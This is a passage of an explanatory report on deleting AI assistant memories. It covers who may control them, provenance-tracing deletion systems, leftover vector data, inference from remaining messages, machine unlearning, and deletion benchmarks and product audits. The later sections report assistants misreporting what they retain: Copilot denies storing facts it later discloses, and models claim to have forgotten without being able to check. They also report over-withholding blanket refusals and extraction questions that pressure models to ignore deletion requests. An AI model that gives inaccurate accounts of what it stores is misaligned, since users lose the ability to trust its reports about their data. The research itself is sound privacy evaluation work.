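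On an ordinary ChatGPT account, turning off saved memories also stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats, and OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT had learned from them for deletion within 30 days. If linked accounts work the same way, a parent who turns off memory could erase more than they expect, including information that the teenager wanted to keep and the parent never saw. The parent also controls whether the teenager's chats can help train future models, a setting that is on by default. A teenager who objects has to persuade the parent or unlink the accounts.

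A California law signed on September 10, 2026, gives parents a further role by requiring chatbot operators to alert them when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips.

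*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favors meaningful parental controls over blanket bans, which would cut children off from useful tools. A parent may also notice things that software can't, such as a teenager giving up friends for an assistant that remembers everything. But some teenagers need privacy from their parents, especially when asking about their sexuality or about violence at home. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a federal bill that would prescribe how parents oversee teenagers' use of AI. That objection is to compulsory controls and largely doesn't apply to optional ones like OpenAI's.

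OpenAI wrote in a letter to California's governor that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognize worrying patterns in teenagers' chats, which is a reason to leave it on. This reason is less persuasive if OpenAI's safety exception still applies when memory is off. On balance, parents should be able to turn memory off but not read it.

### Employers

Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can manage its memory settings, and on the Enterprise and Edu plans they decide how long the company's content is kept.

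Employers have good reason to want this control because they are responsible for client information and may have to produce records in court. National Law Review warns that when employees use consumer chatbots for work, the organization may not control how long the chats are kept or even know what they contain.

That reason doesn't extend to everything an employee types, such as Nadia's plan to resign, and employees have little power to object to the rules. Personal memories can also end up in a workspace by accident. Merging a personal account into a company's ChatGPT Business workspace also merges its memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. An employer can fairly keep Nadia's notes on a client but has no good claim to a memory of her miscarriage, so before a merger the provider should show people which memories will move and let them leave some behind.

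### Caregivers of people with dementia

OpenAI has parental controls for teenagers' accounts but no equivalent for adults'. An adult can name a Trusted Contact, whom ChatGPT may notify of a serious concern about suicide, but the contact has no control over ChatGPT's memory of that adult.

The general law on mental capacity partly settles who decides. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone who can't manage investments may still be able to decide what an assistant should forget. If they can't, anyone deciding for them must act in their best interests, taking account of their past and present wishes and considering less restrictive options. A spouse or daughter doesn't automatically have general authority over the person's accounts.

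A caregiver may know why a memory matters when the user no longer does. Someone with dementia might delete a reminder to turn off the stove, or a warning about a caller who has cheated them before. But letting a caregiver manage these memories can easily turn into surveillance, and a few caregivers steal from the people they care for. Caregivers also have their own interests in what the assistant forgets. For example, the user may have told it that the caregiver shouts at them.

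People in the early stages of dementia could choose a helper in advance and decide which memories the helper may manage. The helper could then keep a reminder about the stove from being deleted, for example, without reading anything else.

### Heirs

The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, although EU countries can make their own rules. France lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after death. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl could access her Facebook account after she was hit by a train and died. They hoped to learn whether she had killed herself. The court reasoned that heirs already inherit letters and diaries, so a social media account should pass to them too.

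Most US states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under this model law, a choice the user made in the provider's online tool generally takes priority, followed by instructions in a will or similar document, and then the provider's terms of service. Executors generally need the user's consent or a court order to read the content of electronic communications, and it is unclear whether a conversation with software counts as an electronic communication.

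The German case shows why heirs may need access, and an assistant might also hold practical information, such as where to find an insurance policy. But people often tell an assistant what they are hiding from their family. If Nadia never told her parents about the miscarriage, they would learn of it from her chats, where they would also read about her brother's drinking. Few people expect their family to inherit a chatbot's notes, whereas a diarist knows that someone may find the diary.

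Providers should ask users whether to erase the assistant's memory of them after they die or pass some of it on. If a user never answers, the safer default is to give heirs practical documents on request and erase the rest after a set period.

### An order for deciding

Four questions, asked in this order, would settle most of these conflicts:

1. **Does a binding duty require someone to keep the information?** If so, they should keep only what the duty covers, and only until it ends.
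2. **Does another person need the information for protection?** A relative's curiosity or an employer's convenience isn't enough.
3. **Can the provider restrict its use instead?** Even after a yes to either of the first two questions, the provider should remove the information from everyday memory and limit who can see it.
4. **If there is no such duty or need, what does the user want?** That wish should prevail, even if the provider or a relative thinks it unwise.

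The legal duty comes first because a provider can't ignore a court order, although it can appeal, as OpenAI did. Restriction comes before the user's wish because it applies only when someone has a good reason to keep the information. Without that condition, a provider could restrict every memory instead of erasing it.

When users can't speak for themselves, a caregiver or executor should try to do what the user would have wanted. Teenagers can usually speak for themselves, so a parent who controls the settings shouldn't be able to veto what a teenager deletes.

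Providers don't always follow a user's wish, even when nobody else has a claim. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) found that at least two providers silently override a user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation if the user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button even once.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a man with early dementia tells his assistant to forget that his doctor told him to stop driving, but his daughter wants the memory kept. The doctor has a record, but the assistant's provider has no duty to keep one. Other road users need protection, but keeping the memory would provide little, since he can drive a familiar route without asking for directions. Taking away his car keys would be far more effective.

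The provider could keep one restricted note and use it only when he asks about driving somewhere. The assistant could then suggest a bus or a lift from his daughter without repeating the diagnosis, which might upset him each time. It should erase everything else, including the chat in which he described how humiliated he felt. His daughter's wishes don't decide whether the note is kept, because its purpose is to protect other people. If he had asked the assistant to forget only the diagnosis, it should have done so.

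In the second case, a 16-year-old tells an assistant that she wants to hurt herself, and her mother gets an alert. A week later the girl asks the assistant to erase the conversation, but her mother wants it kept for a therapist. A duty to alert a parent doesn't by itself require the provider to keep the chat, and no one else is in danger, so under the four questions the provider should erase everything at once.

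That result is hard to accept because the girl may still be at risk, so the second question should also cover immediate danger to the user's own life. The provider would erase the conversation but keep a brief safety note for a few weeks, and it would tell her about the note and when it expires. Her mother wouldn't get the transcript, but the girl could show it to a therapist if she downloaded a copy before it was erased. This exception wouldn't cover grief or avoidance.

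### Disagreements about the order

The court and OpenAI disagreed most clearly about the third question. OpenAI wanted to search the logs and hand over only the relevant ones, which would have kept most conversations private. Stein held that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's proposal. The publishers had reason to distrust a search run by OpenAI, since they couldn't have checked what it missed. An independent expert could have searched the logs for both sides, though that might not have produced the unrelated chats that Stein considered relevant to fair use.

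European and American law can also differ on the first question, so a provider may have to keep a chat under one and erase it under the other. In this case the publishers gave way on most European data, so the conflict remains unresolved and may come up again in a later lawsuit.

OpenAI puts safety ahead of a user's memory settings, while critics of its monitoring doubt that a company should make that judgment at all. In court, OpenAI asked for users' choices about deletion to be respected. Its safety policy is compatible with that request, because a short note about a suicide risk is much narrower than a store of everyone's deleted chats. But given what it asked of the court, OpenAI would be more convincing if it gave users an expiry date for its own notes.

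## Removing a memory and everything derived from it

Suppose nobody else has a claim on Nadia's job plan and she wants it erased. Deleting the message in which she first mentioned it is easy, but the plan can survive in two other ways. The model may have copied it into a summary or a profile entry, or it may be possible to infer the plan from other messages that never mention it. Researchers now have good methods for removing copies, though the strictest ones also delete a lot that the user wanted to keep. They have made much less progress on preventing inference.

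### How a deleted message survives in copies

Assistants write new memories partly from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested a small language model that was given five long conversations to remember. The model wrote 967 summaries and facts from 2,795 messages, and its prompts included earlier summaries and facts as well as new messages. A detail Nadia mentions in May can therefore pass through a summary into a profile entry in July, even if her message is no longer in the prompt.

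Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what happens when a system deletes a fact from the chat text but keeps a summary made from it. They used planted facts, which are invented, hard-to-guess details given to an assistant to see whether they survive deletion. The assistant still revealed a deleted fact from the summary in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the summary, or blacking out the fact in it each cut this to zero. The deletion test covered only 50 chat histories and looked for exact matches, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

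To fix the right summaries, a system has to know which ones came from the deleted message. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Olga Ohrimenko proposes keeping a provenance record, which lists the messages and memories the model saw when it wrote each derived memory. The system can then work out a message's dependence set:

$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \,:\, m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

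Here $\text{context}(m')$ is the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote $m'$. The dependence set of $m$ contains $m$, everything the model wrote with $m$ in the prompt, everything it wrote with any of those texts in the prompt, and so on. To delete $m$, the system removes the whole set and leaves everything else.

Ohrimenko illustrates this with eight messages from a conversation with someone who lives in Paris. Nadia's job plan could follow the same pattern. In message 1 she says she is planning to leave her job, and in message 2 the assistant acknowledges this. In message 3 she asks what to do about her unused vacation. The application puts messages 1 and 3 in the prompt, and in message 4 the assistant advises her to find out whether her employer pays for unused days when someone resigns. In message 5 she asks for a soup recipe, and in message 6 the assistant gives her one.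 In message 7 she asks whether to renew her annual train pass. The application puts messages 1 and 7 in the prompt, and in message 8 the assistant suggests monthly tickets until she knows where she will be working.

Message 1 was in the prompt for messages 2, 4 and 8, and the model didn't use those three to write anything else, so the dependence set is {1, 2, 4, 8}. A search for "leaving my job" would find messages 1 and 2 but could easily miss message 8, which hints at the plan without stating it. The recipe stays. Nadia's questions about vacation and the train pass also stay, because she wrote them herself.

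An assistant whose prompt contains only the last few messages has the same problem. If its prompt for message 8 held just messages 3 to 7, the plan could still affect message 8, because the model wrote message 4 when the plan was in its prompt.

### A system that deletes by dependence

Ohrimenko built this idea into a system called DeLLM. It stores every message in a database, starts the model afresh for each question, and adds to the prompt at most five stored messages that resemble the question. It keeps the prompts short because including the previous exchange in every prompt, as most chatbots do, makes each reply depend on the one before. Deleting one message would then mean deleting everything after it.

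In one test, 100 invented users each gave the system ten statements about themselves and later asked it to forget one. DeLLM then answered 2.5% of the questions about forgotten facts correctly. A model with no memory got 1% to 1.7% right by guessing. After the same requests, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered 96% to 98.5% correctly. DeLLM kept answering every question about the other facts.

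Short prompts made DeLLM less accurate on questions about earlier conversations. It answered 79% correctly with one model and 69% with another, compared with 84% and 76% when the same models were given the whole conversation. On a longer collection of facts about fictional authors, DeLLM did better than the full-history assistant, probably because its prompts contained less irrelevant text.

Deleting every message that resembles the request, the obvious alternative, worked badly. On 20 of the invented users, it could match DeLLM's forgetting only by removing so much that correct answers about the remaining facts fell from 100% to about 26%.

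But a message kept out of every future prompt may still be in storage. Under Ohrimenko's definition, a system can mark messages as unavailable instead of physically deleting them. Some memory systems silence information this way on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one called Kumiho that keeps every old version for auditing and excludes outdated ones from normal searches.

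### What stays on the disk

A delete command often leaves the data in place. Many databases mark the space as free but keep the old contents until something overwrites them. Vector indexes, which store embeddings for search, tend to hide a deleted entry instead of erasing it, because removing it would break the links that the search follows.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested three common vector systems. They deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from ChromaDB and confirmed that normal searches no longer returned them, but could still extract all 500 from the index file. The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after a deletion, which suggests that it also keeps the old entries, though its file format prevented a direct check.

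Software can turn these embeddings back into approximate text. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. From 1,000 invented clinical records they recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drug names. They got almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until they had trained the software on medical text. This attack would probably fail to recover Nadia's dose, but her name is more at risk. The attack requires access to the raw files, which limits it mainly to insiders and thieves, but someone who copies the files today can try again when the software improves.

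Memory software can also copy text when deleting it. Ameur and colleagues examined mem0, an open-source memory layer for assistants, and found that its delete function writes the old text into a history file. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, then deleted every memory that matched the forgotten topics. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in the files.

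A provider can rebuild an index without the deleted entries, but they remain in any backup made earlier. If the provider encrypts a memory and later destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups. When Chakraborttii and colleagues did this, they could no longer recover any personal information. This only works if the key can't be recovered either. In SQLite, a widely used database, a deleted key can still be recovered from the freed space, so the researchers recommend keeping keys in separate, protected hardware.

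Nadia's provider deleted her job plan on September 10, but a copy could remain in its backups until March 2027. If the provider had encrypted the plan and kept the key out of the backups, deleting the key on September 10 would have made the backup copy unreadable that day. But deleting the key to her message would leave the summary that the model wrote from it readable, because the summary has its own key.

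### Keys that depend on other keys

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, links those keys. It calculates the key to each derived memory from the keys to everything the model saw when writing it:

$$k_d = \text{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_d)\big)$$

The keys $k_{p_1}$ to $k_{p_m}$ belong to the memory's "parents", the messages and memories that were in the prompt. $S$ is a master secret, $t_d$ is a random label for the new memory, and only the holder of $S$ can compute $F(S, t_d)$. The symbol $\|$ joins the inputs end to end, and HKDF, a standard function, mixes them into a key.

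Applied to Nadia's plan, it works like this:

1. Nadia sends her message. LinEra computes a key for it from $S$ and the message's label, then encrypts the message.
2. The model writes a weekly summary with her message in the prompt. LinEra makes the summary's key out of the keys to her message and everything else in the prompt.
3. The model later uses the summary to write a profile entry, whose key depends on the summary's key.
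4. Nadia asks for her message to be forgotten. LinEra replaces $S$ with a version that can still compute every other value but not the one for her message.
5. Nobody can now compute the key to the message, so nobody can compute the key to the summary or the profile entry either.

LinEra doesn't have to find the summary or the profile entry for this to work, and old copies in backups become unreadable too. Each derived memory also has its own value, so Nadia can delete one incorrect summary without losing the messages it was based on.

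Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model with 7 billion parameters write the memories. They then asked the system to forget the secrets and acted as an attacker with every file and the current keys. They recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had an independent key, and none with LinEra. These totals include cases where the attacker learned only the subject of the secret or identified it from an embedding. But in 60 cases the model had copied the exact secret into a summary or fact.

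The guarantee holds only if the attacker did not obtain $S$ before the deletion, so $S$ can't be in an old backup. The software also needs access to the model's entire prompt, because it can't cut the link to a parent it didn't record. If Nadia described her plan in two messages, she has to delete both. The files still show that something existed and how many memories came from it, but not what it was about.

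Destroying a key can't be undone, so a provider that offers a recovery period should change $S$ only when the period ends.

### The price of deleting everything

DeLLM and LinEra both treat a text as contaminated if the deleted message was in the prompt, even if it had no effect on the text. Nadia's weekly summary might draw on 150 messages, mostly about dinners and train times, and forgetting any one of them means deleting the whole summary.

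The scale of the loss is easy to work out. Suppose a user forgets a share $p$ of all messages, chosen at random. Each message survives with probability $1 - p$, and a memory written from $f$ messages survives only if all of them do, which has a probability of about $(1-p)^f$. The share of such memories that the user loses is therefore about

$$1 - (1 - p)^f$$

If the user removes 1% of messages, and removing a message also removes every memory based on it, a memory based on four messages has a $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%, chance of being lost. For a memory based on 150 messages, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%.

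Ameur and colleagues' measurements were close to this. In the first row, the model summarized whole sessions and was also given earlier summaries. In the second, it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

| How the model wrote memories | Average messages behind each memory | Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | After forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 181.5 | 73.0% | 99.6% |
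| From four messages at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 32.7% |

Real deletion requests probably destroy less than random ones. Nadia's messages about her job are likely to be in a few chats, so many of them would share the same summaries.

Writing memories from a few messages at a time looks like the better design even for people who never delete anything. On questions about the conversations, memories written this way scored 31.8 out of 100 for matching the words of the correct answers, against 27.8 for those written from whole sessions. The drawback is that the model copied exact secrets more often from short passages, in 68 of the 71 cases compared with 60 for whole sessions. A provider that switched to short passages without also tracing what each memory was derived from would leave more copies behind after a deletion.

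Another way to lose fewer memories is to guess which parts of the prompt mattered. Ameur and colleagues tried counting only the three items closest in meaning to the new memory as its parents. With the small model, forgetting 1% of messages then destroyed 19% of memories instead of 75%. But in the larger test, the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets remained readable. Ohrimenko also suggests relaxing the strict rule for some applications. That is reasonable for an out-of-date shoe size, where a leftover copy is a nuisance, but not for a miscarriage. A provider that uses the looser rule shouldn't tell people that it has erased everything.

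### Rewriting from what remains

Losing a summary matters less if the model can write it again. After forgetting 1% of the messages, Ameur and colleagues had the same model summarize each affected session again without them. The score for answers from whole-session memories had fallen from 27.8 to 13.8, and the new summaries brought it back to 27.9. Rewriting the summaries for 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. When each memory covered a passage of four messages, the model had to rewrite only 57.

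Ohrimenko recommends the same treatment for summaries in DeLLM. If Nadia's profile read "works in logistics, vegetarian, planning to leave her job", the new version would mention only her job in logistics and her diet.

The model has to write the new summary from the surviving messages. Giving it the old summary and telling it to leave out the job plan would be quicker, but the plan would then be in the prompt again and would be removed only if the model followed the instruction. The new summary might also mention that something about her career had changed.

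A provider can rewrite a summary only if it still has the original messages. A provider that discards chats after summarizing them stores less personal data, but when a user wants one detail removed, it must either delete the whole summary or trust a model to edit it. A provider that keeps the chats can rewrite its summaries, but a breach would expose more data. This choice matters less when summaries are short passages, because deleting one loses so little that the provider often doesn't need to rewrite it.

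Existing products would need redesigning before they could remove a memory and everything derived from it without affecting most other memories. When Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to mem0 and forgot two of six messages, only one of the 11 memories survived, because mem0 gives its model the last ten messages each time it writes a memory. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes as an open question how reliably deletions carry through to derived memories in different systems.

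### When other messages give the secret away

Tracing copies can't help if Nadia's other messages imply the plan, because she wrote them herself and they don't depend on the message she deleted. Ohrimenko acknowledges this gap with the example of a user who deletes "I live in Paris" but has also mentioned running beside the Seine.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, define what a deletion has to achieve in such cases. Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret. A sufficient set is a combination of other messages that together imply it, with none to spare, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of all such sets. Deleting the messages $X$ forgets the secret if

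$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The deletion must remove every message that states the secret and a cut, which is a group of supporting messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set.

Suppose Nadia has deleted her message about leaving her job, but three others remain. In them, she asked how much notice her contract requires, asked the assistant to book lunch with a recruiter, and asked whether her employer pays for unused vacation. Each message could have an innocent explanation, but suppose any two together make her plan obvious. If she deletes only the lunch request, the questions about notice and vacation still reveal the plan. To hide it, she has to delete any two of the three messages.

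Now suppose that she manages a team and regularly asks about notice and vacation on its behalf. Those two questions together no longer imply anything. Both remaining sufficient sets include the message about the lunch, so deleting that message is enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well current software can find a cut by designing 456 secrets and placing them in 15 invented conversations. Each conversation covered one to three months of someone's life and averaged 2,893 messages. A typical secret had eight supporting messages, none of which revealed it alone, and about 16 sufficient sets. The smallest cut averaged three messages and never exceeded five.

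The researchers first deleted the message that stated the secret and anything derived from it. They then allowed ten more deletions, which was always enough for a complete cut. In one version, the system deleted the ten messages that its search ranked highest for the request. In the other, which they call guided cleanup, a language model picked ten of the top 20 to delete.

Afterward, a model answered a multiple-choice question about the secret, using either the assistant's normal search or all the surviving evidence, given to it directly. The table gives the share of secrets it got right, as a range over four models. The first two columns of results are for the simplest of the five memory designs, which stores every message word for word.

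| What the system deleted | Simple store, normal search | Simple store, given the evidence | All five designs, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95% | 100% | 94–100% |
| The message stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% | 85–99% |
| That message and the ten top-ranked others | 19–23% | 59–62% | 48–86% |
| That message and ten chosen by a model | 8–11% | 41–46% | 39–76% |

After guided cleanup, more than 40% of the secrets were still recoverable from what the assistant with the simple store had saved. But it could answer only about one question in ten, so a user would probably conclude that it had forgotten.

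The main reason is that the search missed many of the supporting messages. In the simple store, the 20 candidates included on average only 4.5 of the roughly eight supporting messages, and in another design, three. Deleting all 20 barely helped, but deleting ten chosen from a wider pool of 60 lowered the share of recoverable secrets by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

Similarity searches do worst when the clues form a chain. In one example, a user wanted the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Some messages showed who had been hired, others who owned the firm, and others who was married to whom. These messages named the right people and companies but shared little of the request's wording, so the search ranked them from 3rd to 141st. The system deleted two of them, from different links in the chain, but the remaining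 messages still established every link.

Cleanup also deleted messages it should have kept. In the three more elaborate memory designs, about 64% of the messages the model chose to delete had nothing to do with the secret, so users would have lost those messages and still not been safe.

These rates probably overstate what a thief could do, because the model received exactly the relevant messages, while a thief would have to find them among thousands. Zhang and colleagues also built a trail for every secret, so their results don't measure how many real secrets leave one. Still, a person's life is full of such connections, and linking an email account or a calendar adds more.

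Their example suggests that a search should follow names instead of wording. Every message in the chain was one step away from a person or company named in the request, so a system that searched this way could have reached them all. For Nadia's plan, the system could look up the recruiter and everything connected with her.

Even with a better search, a provider shouldn't make these deletions automatically. The provider created the copies of the plan, so it should remove them without a second request. But Nadia may want to keep the record of her lunch with the recruiter. The provider should show her the messages that together reveal the plan, suggest the fewest deletions that would hide it, and let her choose. She may decide that deleting them isn't worthwhile, since her colleagues will learn about the plan in a few months. For the miscarriage, she might also want to remove a canceled scan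 and a question about sick leave.

### What unlearning can do for a trained model

If Nadia allowed training and her chats have already been used to train a newer model, none of these methods can remove them from it. Removing training data from a model is called machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

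Retraining from scratch meets that standard exactly, but it takes far too much computation to do for each request. A less demanding method divides the training data into parts and saves the model at intermediate stages, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, even this takes too much computation for large language models.

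Researchers therefore use approximations. Some run training in reverse on the text to be forgotten, making the model less likely to produce it, and others train the model to reply that it doesn't know. Yoon and colleagues argue that many of these methods only suppress an answer. A model that refuses every question on a subject gets a perfect score on many tests of forgetting, yet rephrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the information back.

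*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) tested how easily forgotten material returns. In a model with 6 billion parameters, one unlearning method reduced accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One further round of training on that text raised it to about 77%. That result alone isn't alarming, because someone who already has the text gains little by teaching it to the model again. But training on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, which suggests that much of the information had remained in the model.

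Xu and colleagues then sent the model up to 100 deletion requests in a row, which is closer to what a provider would face. Some methods damaged the model's performance on everything, and in some cases further training couldn't repair it. They found one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and limited to the targeted material, a combination they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

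*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods are vulnerable because they mostly alter the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and retraining easily reverses those changes. A new method that targets the minor patterns held up much better when the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back. They mainly tested removing hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, which is a different task from removing one person's remark.

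As of late 2026, a provider has no dependable way to remove Nadia's chats from a large model it has already trained. It can filter the model's answers (silencing) and leave her chats out of the next model's training data. If she asks for erasure, the provider should tell her whether her chats went into a model that is still in use and when it expects to retire that model.

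## Testing whether an assistant has forgotten

After her provider deletes the job plan, Nadia may ask the assistant if it still knows about the plan, and it may reply that it has forgotten. Unless the application tells the model what happened in the store, the model can't check, and it may give the same reply whether or not anything was deleted. In the Copilot test from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Copilot said it would not retain a sensitive fact, then used it later in the exchange.

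An assistant's failure to mention a fact is weak evidence that it has forgotten it. The MEMCUT experiments showed that a memory the assistant's search misses looks the same as one that no longer exists. An assistant may also deny having a fact that it can retrieve. Jarin and colleagues found that Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked for it directly, but disclosed it in answer to a different kind of question.

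A deleted exchange can leave traces that ordinary questions don't reveal. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) made Google's Gemma 3 model ignore the stored data belonging to one exchange. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh told it to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. The exchange may have influenced other parts of the memory before its removal.

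### BEMULA: requests typed into a chat

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark for memory software that receives deletion requests as ordinary messages. Its 50 invented users each have a conversation of 96 to 3,500 turns spread over several sessions, and together they make 135 requests of six kinds.

| What the user wants forgotten | How Nadia might ask |
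|---|---|
| One fact | "Forget that I'm planning to leave my job." |
| A combination of facts | "Forget the job plan and my lunch with the recruiter." |
| A whole category | "Delete everything about my health." |
| An inference she never stated | "Forget that I'm unhappy with my manager." |
| A period of time | "Forget everything from March." |
| A fact that has changed | "I'm not leaving after all. Remember that I'm staying." |

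Each conversation has two versions. In one, the user makes the requests and the assistant confirms them. In the other, small talk of similar length takes the place of those messages, and everything else is identical. After reading a version, the system answers questions in a fresh session. The 1,742 questions fall into five groups:

- **Storage:** Can the system state the fact if nobody asked it to forget?
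- **Removal:** After the request, does it report that the fact is unavailable, or give the new value if the fact has changed?
- **Preservation:** Can it still state facts that nobody asked it to delete?
- **Relearning:** Can it take in a new fact of the same type?
- **Extraction:** Does the fact stay hidden when someone asks indirectly, presses the model to ignore the request, or guesses the answer?

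The second version prevents a system from getting credit for forgetting something it never stored. Without it, software with no memory would score perfectly on removal.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, plus a model given the whole conversation in its prompt, each with up to three language models, for a total of 19 combinations. A request passed only if the system correctly answered every question about it and three preservation questions about the same conversation. Sixteen combinations passed none of the 135 requests, and the best passed two, or 1.5%. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only model with which any request passed.

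| System | Storage | Removal | Preservation | Relearning | Extraction | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in prompt | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 1 |
| Basic retrieval | 72.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 11.8% | 0 |
| LangMem | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 35.7% | 2 |
| Mem0 | 87.9% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 12.6% | 0 |
| A-MEM | 73.2% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 0 |
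| LightMem | 94.6% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 10.4% | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 90.6% | 17.9% | 84.7% | 90.4% | 20.0% | 1 |

The pass rate is low partly because a system must get every question for a request right to pass. A request involves about 15 questions on average, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 21% of requests. But no system came close to 90% on removal or extraction.

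The extraction scores may also overstate leakage. Xie and colleagues give credit only if a question drew out the fact in the version without the request and failed to do so in the version with it. A question that failed in both versions therefore counts against the system. They describe LangMem as leaking in roughly two thirds of attacks, but some of those attacks may have failed in both versions.

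Removal usually failed because most of these systems can't delete anything during a conversation. Basic retrieval stores "please forget my address" as one more message alongside the address. SimpleMem writes its notes once and never edits them. LangMem can delete notes, but only those its search retrieves at that moment, and it does worse as conversations get longer. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its removal score fell from 66.7% for the shortest fifth of conversations to 21.9% for the longest fifth. With that model, it also deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including a street address.

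The model with the whole conversation in its prompt had no memory store to delete from, so it could only follow an instruction not to reveal the information. It often also withheld information it was supposed to keep. With DeepSeek, 66 of the 81 preservation failures were blanket replies that it didn't have the information.

Ordinary questions can be misleading when a fact has changed. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% on extraction for these requests, because the old value was usually still stored. If Nadia told such a system that she was staying in her job, it might answer correctly and still hold her earlier plan to leave. Extracting a fact rarely took much ingenuity. For the systems that removed least, indirect questions and guesses generally worked better than pressing the model to ignore the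 request.

BEMULA covers only what happens when someone types a request. The researchers never used a delete function, and they tested software that developers build into assistants, not finished products. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 98 of 100.

### FORGETMENOT: five products and their delete buttons

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues ran the FORGETMENOT audit using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two users and gave each one 83 planted facts, such as an address, an illness or a history of drug use, with rare but plausible details.

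The invented users revealed these facts in two ways. In ordinary chats, they mentioned them while getting help with a task. In the other chats, they asked for help with pasted text, such as an email, that contained words like "remember". The pasted text made some assistants store much more, although the user had never asked them to. The share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and the share that Claude stored rose from 31.3% to 47%.

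The researchers questioned the assistants before deleting anything, after deleting the chats, and after deleting the memories as well, collecting about 3,800 conversations in all. The next table covers the second stage for ordinary chats. It compares what a user could see on the memory page with what the assistants revealed when asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?") and when asked about each fact.

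| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Questions about each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, the memory page showed 21 percentage points less than the specific questions revealed. Someone who used ChatGPT's page to decide what to delete would have missed nearly half of what the assistant could state. Claude's page showed as much as the specific questions revealed, but Claude's answer to the general question left out most of that information.

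In the last stage, the researchers deleted what they could through each product's settings and waited 48 hours. The percentages below are the share of answers that still disclosed the fact. For "Other questions", the researchers hid the request inside a task or pressured the assistant to answer.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, other questions | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, other questions | Average |
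|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Before its memories were deleted, direct questions after ordinary chats drew facts from ChatGPT 35% of the time, so deletion removed only about a quarter of the leakage. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Claude's fell from 10.1% to 0.6%.

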